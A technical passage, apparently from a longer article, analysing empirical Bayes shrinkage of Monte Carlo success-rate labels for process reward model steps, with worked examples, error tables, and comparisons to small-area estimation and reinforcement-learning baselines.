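|---|---|---|---|---|---|
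| Raw label | 0 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Shrunk label | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

The shrunk labels have a variance of 0.8² × 0.06, or about 0.038, which is lower than the true values' variance of 0.048. They understate the differences between steps, whereas raw labels exaggerate them. Counting the shrunk labels near 0 or 1 is therefore not a reliable way to estimate how many steps have true values that extreme.

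This method needs at least two rollouts per step. With one rollout, every observed rate is 0 or 1, and the data can't show whether the rates vary because the steps differ or because of chance. One rollout per prefix can be the most efficient choice for training a reward model on soft labels, but a dataset built that way contains no information about κ.

### How much error shrinkage removes

Before shrinkage, the average MSE is a/n. Substituting the best weight into the formula for the average squared error gives a/(n + κ) after shrinkage. The fraction saved is

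1 − n/(n + κ) = κ/(n + κ)

A shrunk label from n rollouts is therefore as accurate, on average, as a raw label from n + κ rollouts. In the example, shrinkage has the same effect as adding four rollouts per step, reducing the MSE from 0.012 to 0.0096. The typical error (the square root of the MSE) falls proportionally less, from 0.110 to 0.098.

The table gives the reduction in MSE for three prior strengths. The second column shows the standard deviation of the step values when their mean is 0.6.

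| κ | Spread of step values | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 11% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| 4 | 0.22 | 33% | 20% | 11% | 6% |
| 16 | 0.12 | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

Shrinkage helps most when there are few rollouts and the step values lie close to the target. A larger κ increases the benefit because it means the target is a better estimate of each step's value.

The prior strength can also be written as κ = (1 − ρ)/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two rollouts from the same prefix. The rough estimate of ρ for VisualPRM400K was 0.64, which makes κ about 0.56. With 16 rollouts per step, moving every label in that dataset toward the overall average would remove only about 3% of the MSE from sampling. Step values vary too much across the dataset for the overall average to be informative about individual steps, so a developer would need a target more specific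 to each step.

### When there are too few groups

These savings assume that μ and κ are known, but in practice both come from the data. For normal errors with equal variances, Datta and Ghosh derive the exact cost of estimating them. When the target is the average of m groups, the saving is multiplied by

1 − 3/m

A potential 20% reduction in error shrinks to 5% with four groups, 13% with nine, 18% with 30 and 19% with 100. The formula is only approximate for success counts.

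If a developer estimated κ from nine steps in the example, a typical number for one solution, the observed variance would have a standard error of about 0.025. It could easily be 0.035, which would give a κ of about 10 and a label of 0.35 for a step with 3 successes in 16 rollouts. It could also easily be 0.085, which would give a κ of about 2 and a label of 0.24 for the same step.

Overestimating κ does more harm than underestimating it. Using a κ of 2 instead of the correct 4 still reduces the MSE by about 16%, but a κ of 10 reduces it by only about 3%. In general, shrinkage improves on the raw labels as long as the target gets less than twice its best weight. In the example, the best weight is 0.2, so shrinkage increases the MSE once κ is above about 10.7.

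In the worst case, the observed variance is no larger than sampling error alone would produce. The estimated σ² is then zero, the estimated κ is infinite, and every step gets the same label. If the true κ is 4, the MSE of these labels is four times that of the raw labels. *Second-order unbiased naive estimator of mean squared error for EBLUP* (2016) notes that a standard likelihood method can estimate the variance between areas as zero when there are few areas, even though a true variance of zero is unrealistic. Rao and Rao describe an adjusted likelihood method that always gives a positive estimate.

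The choice of method can also matter a lot. Datta and Ghosh estimated median family income in 15 southeastern US states from survey data with an average sampling variance of about 2.16 million. A standard method put the variance between states at 161,617, while a fully Bayesian one, which averages over all plausible values, put it at 1,735,616. A state's own survey would get a weight of 7% if the first estimate were used in the weight formula and 45% if the second were used.

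A developer with thousands of problems can avoid most of this uncertainty by estimating κ from all of them together. Han, Moparthi and colleagues do this for advertisements by pooling the within-group spread across all groups at the same level. κ is then effectively known, so only the target has to be estimated from the nine steps, and the saving is multiplied by 1 − 1/9 instead of 1 − 3/9. A potential saving of 20% becomes 18% instead of 13%.

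Their method assumes that σ² is the same in every group, which is reasonable for advertisements because the rates are all low and vary little. Problems differ much more. If a problem's steps have an average value of 0.95, their variance can't exceed 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so the 0.048 from the example would be impossible. It makes more sense to assume that κ is the same for every problem. The developer can estimate κ by dividing the sum of the within-step variances a over all problems by the sum of the between-step variances σ².

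### Why shrunk labels look more certain than they are

In the example, the beta distribution for a step with 3 successes in 16 has a standard deviation of 0.097. That figure treats μ and κ as exactly known, so it leaves out the uncertainty about how far the label should have moved. Small-area statisticians had the same problem until Prasad and Rao worked out an approximate correction in 1990. They split the MSE into three parts:

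- g₁ is the error that would remain if the target and the variances were known, which is γψ in the Fay–Herriot model.
- g₂ is the extra error from estimating the target.
- g₃ is the extra error from estimating the variance between areas.

Their estimate of the MSE is g₁ + g₂ + 2g₃. The g₃ term is doubled because substituting an estimated variance into g₁ makes g₁ too small, on average, by about g₃.

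With 15 areas, the correction can be large. When Datta and Ghosh gave every state the same sampling variance, the direct survey estimate for Delaware had a standard error of about $1,470. The standard error of the shrunk estimate was $910 under the full formula, but would be about $540 if g₃ were left out. Shrinkage still helped, but by much less than it would appear to without g₃. When they used each state's actual sampling variance, the estimated MSE for North Carolina and Florida was higher with shrinkage than without it.

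*Small Area Estimation using EBLUPs under the Nested Error Regression Model* (2022) explains that Prasad and Rao's approximation improves as the number of areas grows while the sample in each area stays small. Step labels fit this case, since a dataset may have a million steps with 8 rollouts each. The correction is tiny if all the steps share one target and one κ, but it matters when the developer estimates the target or κ from a single problem.

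Rao and Rao report that Prasad and Rao's formula remains accurate when the local effects are not normal, but needs a further correction when the sampling errors are not normal. Sampling errors from 8 rollouts are far from normal when p is near 0 or 1. Instead of using the formula, a developer can put a prior on μ and κ and average over their plausible values. The Census Bureau uses a Bayesian measure of this kind for its income and poverty estimates.

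### When unusual steps get worse

Shrinkage reduces the average error, but it increases the error for steps whose true values are far from the target. For a step with value p, the MSE after shrinkage is

w²p(1 − p)/n + (1 − w)²(p − μ)²

In the example, with w = 0.8, shrinkage helps steps with values between about 0.27 and 0.86 and harms the rest:

| Step value p | MSE of raw label | MSE of shrunk label |
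|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.014 |
| 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| 0.6 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

If the step values follow the beta distribution, shrinkage makes the estimate worse for about one step in five. These include steps with very low values, which are often where the reasoning went wrong.

Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon (2019), in *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments*, found the same pattern in data from 17 Facebook experiments that compared between 3 and 72 versions of a message. They treated the measured results as the truth, simulated new experiments at a fifth of the original size, and applied the James–Stein rule. The MSE fell by about 15% on average and did not rise in any experiment. Errors shrank for at least 85% of the versions, and those that got worse mostly had extreme results. The 95% intervals also contained the true value less often for the extreme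 versions. However, the simulated errors were normally distributed, so the simulation doesn't test shrinkage on counts as small as those from 8 or 16 rollouts.

Efron and Morris proposed a remedy in 1971, *limited translation* rules, which compromise between the shrunk estimate and the raw one. The simplest kind limits how far any estimate can move. In the example, a developer could set the limit at half the typical sampling error, or 0.055. A label of 0 would then rise to 0.055 instead of 0.12, and 3 successes in 16 would become 0.24 instead of 0.27. For a step with p = 0.05, the limit reduces the MSE from 0.014 to 0.006. The average reduction in error drops only from 20% to 18.5%.

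Unusual steps may also belong to a second group. Suppose half the steps have a value of 0.1 and the other half 0.9. The mean is 0.5, the variance is 0.16 and κ is 0.56, so the beta-binomial formula turns 3 successes in 16 into 0.20. But a step with a value of 0.9 would almost never fail 13 times in 16, so the best estimate is 0.10. The formula can't produce this estimate because it only moves labels toward the mean, and 0.10 is further from the mean than the raw label of 0.19. Efron notes that the shape of the prior can also be estimated from the data without assuming a particular family of curves. A developer with a million labelled steps has enough data to try this.

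### Choosing a better target

Fay and Herriot shrank each local estimate toward a prediction because similar places are a better guide to a place with 500 residents than the average place is. A good prediction leaves less variation for the local effect to explain, which lowers σ² and raises κ.

In the example, the average within-step variance a is 0.192 and the variance between steps is 0.048, so κ is 4. Suppose the developer predicts each step's value from the problem's difficulty and the step's position, and the predictions explain half the variance between steps. The remaining variance is 0.024, so κ is 0.192/0.024 = 8, and the saving with 16 rollouts rises from 20% to 33%. If the predictions explain three quarters of the variance, κ is 16 and the saving is 50%. Each label moves toward its own prediction, so the order of the labels can also change.

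The prediction can also come from a more complex model. Rao and Rao describe work that uses random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. In one set of tests, random forests performed well even when the true relationship was a straight line and ordinary regression was the natural choice. The method needs a large number of areas, which is rarely a problem with step labels.

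The target can also come from shrinkage at several levels. Han, Moparthi and colleagues start from the average for the whole platform and move down through audience, game and campaign to the individual advertisement. The estimate at each level becomes the target for the next, and each level has its own κ. An advertisement with no data uses the estimate from the level above. In a replay of past traffic, choosing advertisements with these estimates raised the predicted rate of play by 8.14%, compared with 2.80% for an equally long random selection. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of shrinkage, because it didn't include a selection by raw rates.

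A poor target does limited damage on average if the developer estimates κ from the distances between the labels and that target. Bad predictions increase those distances, which lowers κ and leaves the labels closer to their raw values. Some groups of steps can still be harmed. If the predictions are good for most problems but consistently too high for geometry, the estimated κ will be large, and shrinkage will bias the geometry labels upward.

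Rao and Rao discuss *observed best prediction*, a method designed for models that may be wrong. It fits the prediction to minimise the estimated error of the final shrunk estimates, rather than to make the observed data most likely. Areas with noisier data get more influence on the fit because their estimates rely most on the prediction. In a dataset that mixes labels from 8 and 32 rollouts, the steps with 8 would therefore count for more when the developer fits the target. The method can do much better than the standard one when the model is wrong, and it does about as well when the model is right, provided there are many areas.

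## Shrinking toward the problem-level value

The completer's success rate on a problem is a more specific target for shrinking that problem's step labels than one overall average. Shrinking every label toward the overall average helps little, because step values vary too much across a dataset. Many developers already have the data needed to estimate the problem-level rate.

### Where the target comes from

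Labelling starts with whole solutions. Chen and colleagues, for example, sampled 15 solutions to each problem before running 8 rollouts from every step. If the completer generated those solutions, each one is also a rollout from the bare problem, so the share with the right answer estimates the problem-level value without further sampling. With 15 solutions, this estimate has a standard error of at most 0.13, compared with up to 0.18 for a label from 8 rollouts.

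If another model wrote the solutions, the completer also has to attempt each problem from the start. Sixteen whole solutions take about as many tokens as 32 average rollouts. That adds 3% to the tokens used for labelling if the developer labels 15 nine-step solutions per problem, but 44% if they label only one.

The data then have three levels, which are all problems, one problem and one step, and the estimate at each level can serve as the target for the level below. Suppose the completer solves the fraction problem in 12 of 16 attempts, which gives a target of 0.75. With a prior strength κ of 4, a step with K successes in 8 rollouts gets the label (K + 3)/12. The label for the faulty step 5x = 6x − 7, which had 2 successes, rises from 0.25 to 0.42.

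Shrinking the labels toward the problem-level value is sensible because that value equals the average step value at every depth, by the averaging rule for the tree of solutions. However, the step values spread out with depth as some solutions go wrong and others approach the answer. The table shows this spread for the fraction problem, assuming that a slip in step 1 still leaves a value of 0.10 after step 2.

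| Position | Average step value | Variance of step values | κ | MSE removed, n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | 0.73 | 0.044 | 3.5 | 30% |
| After step 2 | 0.73 | 0.125 | 0.6 | 7% |
| Finished solution | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0 | 0% |

The target is therefore most useful early in a solution and says almost nothing about the last steps.

The averaging rule also requires the developer to label the completer's solutions without selecting among them. If the developer labels only solutions with wrong answers, the average value in this example is 0.57 after step 1 and 0.27 after step 2, so a target of 0.73 would be much too high.

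### Evidence from reinforcement learning

The best evidence that this kind of shrinkage works on small success counts comes from reinforcement learning. A model writes several solutions to each problem and receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes a solution more likely if its reward is above a *baseline* and less likely if it is below. The baseline is usually the model's average reward over perhaps 4 or 8 solutions to the same problem, which estimates the problem-level value.

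Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, move this average toward the average of the whole batch, which in their main experiments has 64 problems with 4 solutions each. The batch average gets the weight

v/(s + v)

where v is the average sampling variance of a problem's success rate and s is the variance of the true success rates between problems. This is the weight κ/(n + κ) in different notation.

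The baseline for a solution must not depend on that solution's own reward, so Zeng and colleagues use a *leave-one-out* construction. They combine the average reward of the other three solutions to the same problem with the average reward across the other 63 problems, using a weight also estimated from the other problems. Suppose one of four solutions is correct, the other problems average 0.6, and that average gets a weight of 0.25. The correct solution gets a baseline of 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. Each wrong solution gets 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.40.

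To measure the gain, Zeng and colleagues sampled 128 extra solutions per problem from a 4-billion-parameter model and treated the success rates as the true values. In a separate experiment, they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with five random seeds. The accuracy columns compare three baselines in that experiment.

| Solutions per problem | Fall in baseline MSE | Problem average only | Batch average only | Shrinkage |
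|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 54.5% | 54.2% | 55.2% |
| 4 | 25% | 56.3% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| 8 | 13% | 58.3% | 57.2% | 58.9% |

The accuracy gains over the problem average are small, between about 1.4 and 2.3 standard errors each, but shrinkage did best in every row. The reductions in MSE closely match theory, which predicts 40%, 24% and 13% with a single prior strength of about 1.15. This means the average over all problems adds only about as much information as one extra rollout. For a developer who already has 15 solutions per problem, shrinking the problem-level value toward the overall average would reduce its MSE by only about 7%.

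That calculation accounts for a shortcut in the method. Zeng and colleagues estimate s from the observed success rates without subtracting sampling noise, so their weight is roughly κ/(n + 2κ) and never exceeds one half. Han, Zhou and colleagues (2026) deliberately do the same in *EBPO*, because the subtraction can produce a negative variance. Unless κ is large, the shortcut reduces the saving only slightly, for example from 33% to 31% when κ = 4 and n = 8.

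Shrinkage improves the training updates less than it improves the baseline estimate, because much of the noise in the updates comes from which solutions the model happens to write, and no baseline removes that. Zeng and colleagues compared training updates with a reference update computed from 256 solutions per problem. Shrinkage reduced the squared error of the update by 12.5%, 8.6% and 5.7% for 2, 4 and 8 solutions, respectively. During full training runs on four models, it reduced the estimated variance of the updates by between 11% and 67%.

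The benefit also depends on how similar the problems are. Zeng and colleagues trained a model on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, mixing two puzzle sizes each time. With four and five people, shrinkage raised accuracy from 20.3% to 25.7%. With two and nine people, where difficulty varied far more, the method gave the batch average less weight and raised accuracy from 31.1% to 34.3%. *EBPO* suggests grouping problems by topic or difficulty, because an average over arithmetic and calculus problems represents neither group well.

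Yu, Kothawade and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to image generators in *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage*. Their model learns how to space the steps that turn noise into a picture, and it tries several schedules for each text prompt. They shrink each prompt's average reward toward the batch average by an amount that depends on the prompt's number of tries. They subtract sampling noise from the variance between prompts and set negative results to zero. They prove that the shrunk baseline has a lower MSE than the leave-one-out average if rewards are normally distributed. That assumption suits continuous image scores better than right-or-wrong answers.

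An estimate can also shrink toward the same problem's results from earlier passes through the training data, instead of toward the average of other problems. *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* uses this approach. It starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. On each pass, it multiplies the old counts by a discount factor and adds the new ones. With a factor of 0.5 and 2 successes in 8 rollouts on the first pass, the counts become 2.5 successes and 6.5 failures. If the second pass gives 5 successes in 8, they become 6.25 and 6.25, so the estimate is 0.5 instead of the raw 0.625.

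The discounted estimator's lowest MSE was 0.0083, measured against success rates from 128 extra solutions. Adding equal numbers of imaginary successes and failures to every problem gave 0.0108 at best. An empirical Bayes version, with a beta prior shared by all problems, beat the raw success rates but not the best discounted estimate. A problem's own history apparently predicted its success rate better than the other problems did. The comparison somewhat favours the discounted estimator, because its discount factor was chosen by searching over many values, while the empirical Bayes version needs no tuning.

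Old results can also be misleading, because the model changes as it learns. Accuracy was highest with a discount factor of 0.75 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.5 for a 1.7-billion-parameter one, whose success rates kept changing for longer. With no discounting, the smaller model did slightly worse than with raw success rates. In step labelling, if the completer stays fixed, earlier rollouts from the same prefix are as good as new ones, and the developer can add them to K and n.

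*EvoSteer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the full hierarchy. It trains a model to assemble teams of AI agents, which requires estimating how often an untrained reference version solves each task. It shrinks the average for each category of tasks toward the overall average with a prior strength of 2. After leaving out the result under evaluation, it then shrinks the task's own average toward the category's with a strength of 0.5. An intermediate level, with a strength of 4, matters only if a task comes with a success rate from earlier records. *EvoSteer* sets these strengths by hand instead of estimating them.

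Almost all the information comes from the task level. The combined estimate predicted whether a reference attempt would succeed with an AUC of 0.812, meaning that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure about 81% of the time. The average for the task's family scored 0.506, hardly better than guessing. Replacing the measured estimate with a freely learned number lowered performance on six benchmarks by 6.59 percentage points. This comparison shows that measuring success rates helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of shrinkage because it didn't include the raw task average.

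### Why a biased baseline is harmless and a biased label is not

These results don't carry over directly to step labels, because a baseline can be biased without biasing what the model learns. The proof is short:

1. The update for one solution is (r − b) × g, where r is its reward, b is the baseline and g is the gradient of the solution's log-probability.
2. The average of g over all the solutions the model might write is zero. The probabilities of those solutions always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0.
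3. If b does not depend on the solution, the average of b × g is b times zero.

The baseline therefore drops out of the average update, whatever its value. A baseline that is 0.3 too high makes training noisier but doesn't change its average direction. The third step is valid because the baseline excludes the solution's own reward.

A label has no such protection, because training moves the PRM's score toward the average label. If the developer replaces K/n with a shrunk label, that average becomes

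w × p + (1 − w) × m

where m is the target and w is the weight on the step's own rollouts. For 5x = 6x − 7, with p = 0.20, m = 0.75 and w = 2/3, the average is 0.38. More examples of such steps would only bring the PRM closer to 0.38.

Shrinkage thus reduces sampling error, which training can average out, and adds bias, which training keeps. Suppose a network gives the same score to several steps with p = 0.6, all from problems with m = 0.75, and each step has 8 rollouts. The score settles at the average of their labels, and its MSE depends on how many steps the network pools:

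| Steps pooled | MSE with raw labels | MSE with shrunk labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.016 |
| 7 | 0.0043 | 0.0044 |
| 100 | 0.0003 | 0.0026 |

Shrinkage nearly halves the error of a single label, but it no longer helps once the network pools seven labels. The bias can cancel if the network also pools steps whose values lie above their targets, but the network is then giving different steps the same score.

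A higher target also increases the penalty for failure in a baseline but reduces it in a step label. When every solution to a problem fails, an unshrunk baseline is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Shrinkage raises the baseline above 0, so the failed solutions become less likely. *EBPO* makes this penalty larger when the overall success rate is higher, which makes sense because failure is then more surprising. In a step label, a higher target raises the value of a failed step. With κ = 4, a step with no successes in 8 rollouts gets a label of 0.25 if the problem-level value is 0.75 but only 0.04 if it is 0.125, even though zero successes on the easier problem are stronger evidence of a mistake.

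This is reasonable if the developer wants to estimate p, since a zero on an easy problem is more likely to be partly bad luck, but it is a poor way to judge correctness. SCAN's correction divides by the problem-level value, so a zero stays at zero.

### Why the worst step stays the worst

Shrinkage also can't change which step of a solution looks worst if every step has the same number of rollouts. To see why, take two steps of the same problem with success counts K₁ and K₂ and the same n, m and κ. The difference between their shrunk labels is

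(K₁ + κm)/(n + κ) − (K₂ + κm)/(n + κ) = (K₁ − K₂)/(n + κ)

The target m cancels, and n + κ is positive, so the difference has the same sign as K₁ − K₂. The step with fewer successes keeps the lower label, and ties remain ties, even if m is badly wrong or the developer estimated κ from the same data.

Shrinkage doesn't strengthen the evidence that two steps differ either. It multiplies both the gap between their labels and the standard error of that gap by n/(n + κ), so a gap of 1.5 standard errors remains 1.5 standard errors.

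A more flexible prior doesn't change this, because the best estimate of p rises with K for any prior that all the steps share. Li and colleagues identified unreliable steps by the chance that p is below a threshold, and ranking steps by that chance also gives the same order. Gu and Koenker (2020), in *Invidious Comparisons*, prove a similar result for measurements with normal errors of equal variance. They also warn that even with the best method, a unit selected for the top tenth may have only about an even chance of belonging there when the noise is about as large as the true differences.

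Shrinkage can also preserve the order of whole solutions to one problem, depending on how the developer combines the step labels. Ranking solutions by their lowest or average label gives the same order before and after shrinkage, but multiplying the labels can give a different order. Suppose each step gets 8 rollouts, and one two-step solution has 8 and 1 successes while another has 3 and 3. The products of the raw labels are 0.125 and 0.141, so the second solution ranks higher. With m = 0.75 and κ = 4, the products become 0.31 and 0.25, and the first ranks higher.

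Shrinkage toward the problem-level value changes comparisons between problems more often, and it is useful for these comparisons. A step with 5 successes in 8 rollouts on a problem with a value of 0.75 gets a label of 0.67. A step with 6 successes in 8 on a problem with a value of 0.125 gets 0.54. The raw labels, 0.625 and 0.75, rank the two steps in the opposite order. If κ is right for both problems, the shrunk labels are closer to the step values on average, so they are better calibrated and give a better ranking across problems.

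Shrinkage also changes which steps fall below a fixed cut-off. A developer who flags steps with raw labels below 0.5 will flag those with 3 or fewer successes in 8 rollouts. After shrinkage, the steps below 0.5 are those with 2 or fewer successes on the easier problem and 5 or fewer on the harder one. The developer could flag the same steps as with the shrunken labels by applying a different cut-off to the raw counts for each problem.

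### What unequal counts change

The proof fails if the steps have different numbers of rollouts, because labels based on fewer rollouts move further toward the problem-level value. The numbers differ whenever a developer samples adaptively, as in *From Static to Dynamic*, or pools rollouts from several solutions that share their first steps.

With m = 0.75 and κ = 4, the worst step can change:

| Step | Rollouts | Successes | Raw label | Shrunk label |
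|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B | 32 | 10 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

Step A has the lower raw label, but its four rollouts are weak evidence against a target of 0.75, so Step B has the lower label after shrinkage. Shrinkage never moves a label past the target, so two labels can change order only if they are on the same side of it.

Henderson and Newton (2013), in *Making the cut*, point out that ranking by raw estimates fills the top of a list with the noisiest units, since these produce the most extreme values. *Targeted Parameter Estimation for Robust Empirical Bayes Ranking* (2025) explains that shrinkage makes such units less likely to rank highly. The same reasoning applies to the bottom of a list, where a developer looks for mistakes.

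Shrinkage can also overcorrect. *Prior Distributions for Ranking Problems* (2016) gives an example from a genetic study of type 2 diabetes, in which a normal prior ranked a large but noisy effect below many tiny, precisely measured ones. It recommends an exponential prior for general use, or a prior whose shape comes from the data. Henderson and Newton's method discounts noisy units less than most alternatives do. It ranks units by how likely they are to belong near the top, to make the reported list overlap as much as possible with the true one.

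When some steps have few rollouts, ranking steps by shrunk label can give a different order from ranking them by the chance that their value is very low. Suppose one step has no successes in 4 rollouts and another has 9 in 32. With the same target and κ, their shrunk labels are 0.375 and 0.333, so the second step looks worse. But under the beta prior, the chance that the step's value is below 0.2 is 15% for the first step and 3% for the second. A developer who wants the best estimate of each step's value should use the shrunk labels. One who is looking for steps with very low values should rank by the chance of a low value, or run more rollouts from the first step.

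A prior strength that varies with position has a similar effect, even when every step has 8 rollouts. In the fraction problem, κ is 3.5 after step 1 and 0.6 after step 2, with a target of 0.73 for both. If step 1 has 1 success and step 2 has 2, the raw labels are 0.125 and 0.25. The shrunk labels are 0.31 and 0.28, so step 2 now looks worse. The order reverses because the problem-level value predicts the first step's value reasonably well but the second's poorly.

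## Shrinking toward the parent step

Step values drift away from the problem-level value as a solution goes on, so that value is a poor shrinkage target for labels on later steps. The parent step's value is usually closer to the value being estimated. A developer who labels every step already has an estimate of the parent's value from its rollouts.

### Why a parent's value is the average of its children's values

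Every rollout from a parent prefix starts by writing a next step. Let π(s) be the probability that the completer writes step s, and V(s) the step value once it has done so. The rollout succeeds if the completer writes some step and then reaches the right answer from there, so the parent's value q is

q = sum over all possible steps s of π(s) × V(s)

This is the average of the children's values, weighted by how often the completer writes each child. It is a case of the *tower property* of conditional expectation, under which today's best forecast equals the average of tomorrow's best forecasts. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) proves the same rule for a robot's chance of completing a task. A sequence with this property is a *martingale*, which may rise or fall at each step but stays level on average.

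The rule also limits how far a value can move in one step:

1. A step value lies between 0 and 1, so its square is never larger than the value itself.
2. The average of the squared children's values is therefore at most the average of the values, which is q.
3. The variance of the children's values is the average square minus q², so it is at most q − q², or q(1 − q).

If a prefix has a value of 0.5, the values of its children can have a variance of up to 0.25. The variance reaches this limit only if the next step settles the outcome.

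Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result about the whole solution in *BRIAR*, a method for training reasoning models on trees of partial solutions. The expected squared changes in value over all the steps add up to exactly q(1 − q), where q is now the problem-level value. Each change averages zero whatever came before it, so changes at different steps are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the final value. That variance is q(1 − q) because the final value is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the fraction problem, the expected squared changes are 0.044 at step 1, 0.081 at step 2 and 0.072 from there to the answer, which makes 0.197, or 0.73 × 0.27. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026) states the same result for the steps after any prefix. If the prefix has a value of 0.95, the expected squared changes over all the remaining steps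 add up to only 0.0475.

### How much closer the parent is

This fixed total gives a simple formula for the prior strength κ. Suppose r steps remain, including the one that needs a label, and each accounts for an equal share of the remaining squared change. The step's value then has a variance of q(1 − q)/r around its parent's value, and the average of p(1 − p) over the possible next steps is q(1 − q)(1 − 1/r). Dividing the second by the first gives

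κ = r − 1

The parent step therefore counts as eight imaginary rollouts at the first step of a nine-step solution, four at the fifth, and none at the last.

In practice, the developer has only the parent's label, which has its own sampling error. With n rollouts per step, the share of the MSE that the best weighting removes falls from (r − 1)/(n + r − 1) to (r − 1)/(n + 2r − 1). The table compares the possible targets for a nine-step solution with 8 rollouts per step.

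| Step | MSE removed, exact problem-level value | MSE removed, exact parent value | MSE removed, parent label from 8 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 32% |
| 3 | 20% | 43% | 29% |
| 5 | 9% | 33% | 24% |
| 7 | 3% | 20% | 15% |
| 9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

From the third step on, even a noisy parent label is a better target than an exact problem-level value. At the first step, the parent is the problem itself, so the choice of target matters only if the developer has more than 8 attempts at the problem.

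Assuming equal shares is generous, because a step's value often stays nearly level and then drops abruptly at a mistake. In the fraction problem, κ after step 2 is 0.9 if the target is the exact parent value and 0.6 if it is the problem-level value, so with 8 rollouts, shrinking toward the exact parent value would save 10% instead of 7%. Shrinking the label of 5x = 6x − 7 toward its parent with about this strength would raise it from 0.25 to about 0.30.

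### When the averaging rule fails

The rule applies when the steps are distributed as if the completer had written them. A dataset can break this condition in several ways.

A model other than the completer may have written the solution. From the correct first step of the fraction problem, the completer makes the algebra slip 20% of the time. If a weaker model wrote the second step and slips 60% of the time, the average value of its steps is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.50. The parent's value is still 0.80, because the completer produces the rollouts that define it. Shrinking toward the parent would then use a target that is 0.30 too high on average.

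Selecting solutions by their final answer has a similar effect, even when the completer wrote them. A step appears in wrong-answer solutions in proportion to π(s)(1 − V(s)), so the average value of the next step in such solutions is

q − σ²/(1 − q)

where σ² is the variance of the children's values. After the correct first step, q is 0.80 and σ² is 0.09, which gives 0.35. In solutions chosen because they ended right, the average is q + σ²/q, or 0.91. SCAN runs its rollouts only on solutions with wrong answers, so a parent value would be much too high a target for its labels.

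*When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* defines the success probability relative to the model that collects the data, the history so far and the remaining budget. If a developer gives each new rollout the same full token budget, a rollout from step 6 has more tokens left to finish the problem than one that started at step 5 and had to write step 6 first. On long problems, the child step's value would then tend to be higher than the averaging rule predicts.

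Trees of rollouts can also skew the estimate of a parent's value, because a search may spend many rollouts on a prefix that the completer rarely reaches. Suppose a developer pools 24 rollouts from 5x = 6x − 7 with 8 from 5x = 6x − 14 to estimate the parent's value. The success rate would average 0.39 instead of 0.80. *EPIG-Tree* (2026), which chooses where to branch during reinforcement learning, corrects for this by weighting each prefix by how often the model reaches it. That frequency is hard to estimate for language models, which seldom produce exactly the same prefix twice.

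*TreeHCA* (2026) deliberately alters the probabilities of next steps when sampling, then weights each child by the inverse of the factor by which its probability changed. In the example with the weaker writer, sampling halves the frequency of the correct line and triples that of the slip, so the weights are 2 and 1/3. The weighted average is 0.4 × 2 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 1/3 × 0.20 = 0.80, the parent's true value. The correction in *TreeHCA* is only approximate because it uses estimated factors on trees that grow adaptively.

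Weighting corrects an average over several children, but a typical PRM dataset has only one child per parent, so the developer can correct the target instead. Both labels are unbiased, so the average drop from parent label to child label, over many solutions of the same kind, estimates how much too high the parent is as a target. Subtracting that average removes the bias for the group as a whole, but not for each step.

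### Borrowing from the next step

Information can also flow backward along a solution. The next step's value equals the current step's value on average, so rollouts from the next step are evidence about the current one. Sun and colleagues use them in a method called *ComMCS*, which replaces a step's label with

c × (its own success rate) + (1 − c) × (the next step's success rate)

Shrinking a step's label toward the parent biases it, because the parent has one fixed value that usually differs from the step's own. The next step varies from one solution to another, and its value is sometimes higher and sometimes lower. These differences cancel out on average, so mixing in the next step leaves the label unbiased for any fixed c. Training the reward model can then average out the label's errors, as it can with raw soft labels. However, the differences may not cancel within a subset of solutions.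 In wrong-answer solutions, giving the next step a weight of 0.2 would lower the label of the correct first step by 0.09 on average.

The variance of the mixed label has two parts. Let p be the current step's value, σ² the variance of the next step's value, and n the number of rollouts from each step.

1. The current step's success rate has variance p(1 − p)/n.
2. The next step's success rate varies because different next steps have different values, which contributes σ², and because of sampling error, which contributes (p(1 − p) − σ²)/n on average.
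3. The completer runs the two sets of rollouts independently, and the current step's sampling error averages zero whatever the next step turns out to be. The covariance is therefore zero.
4. The total is c² × p(1 − p)/n + (1 − c)² × (σ² + (p(1 − p) − σ²)/n).

With p = 0.5, n = 8 and σ² = 0.1, the current step's success rate has a variance of 0.25/8 = 0.031, and the next step's has a variance of 0.1 + 0.15/8 = 0.119. The best weights are inversely proportional to the variances, which gives c = 0.79 and a combined variance of 0.0247. A raw label would need 0.25/0.0247, or about 10, rollouts to be as precise. In Sun and colleagues' simulation, ComMCS with 8 rollouts similarly had about the same variance as a raw label with 10.

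The next step's 8 rollouts add the equivalent of only two because they all start from the same next step. This is the cluster sampling formula again, with ρ equal to σ²/(p(1 − p)), here 0.4. The gain depends on how much the next step decides:

| Variance of the next step's value, with p = 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best weight on the next step | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
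| Equivalent number of rollouts | 16 | 11.3 | 10.1 | 9 |

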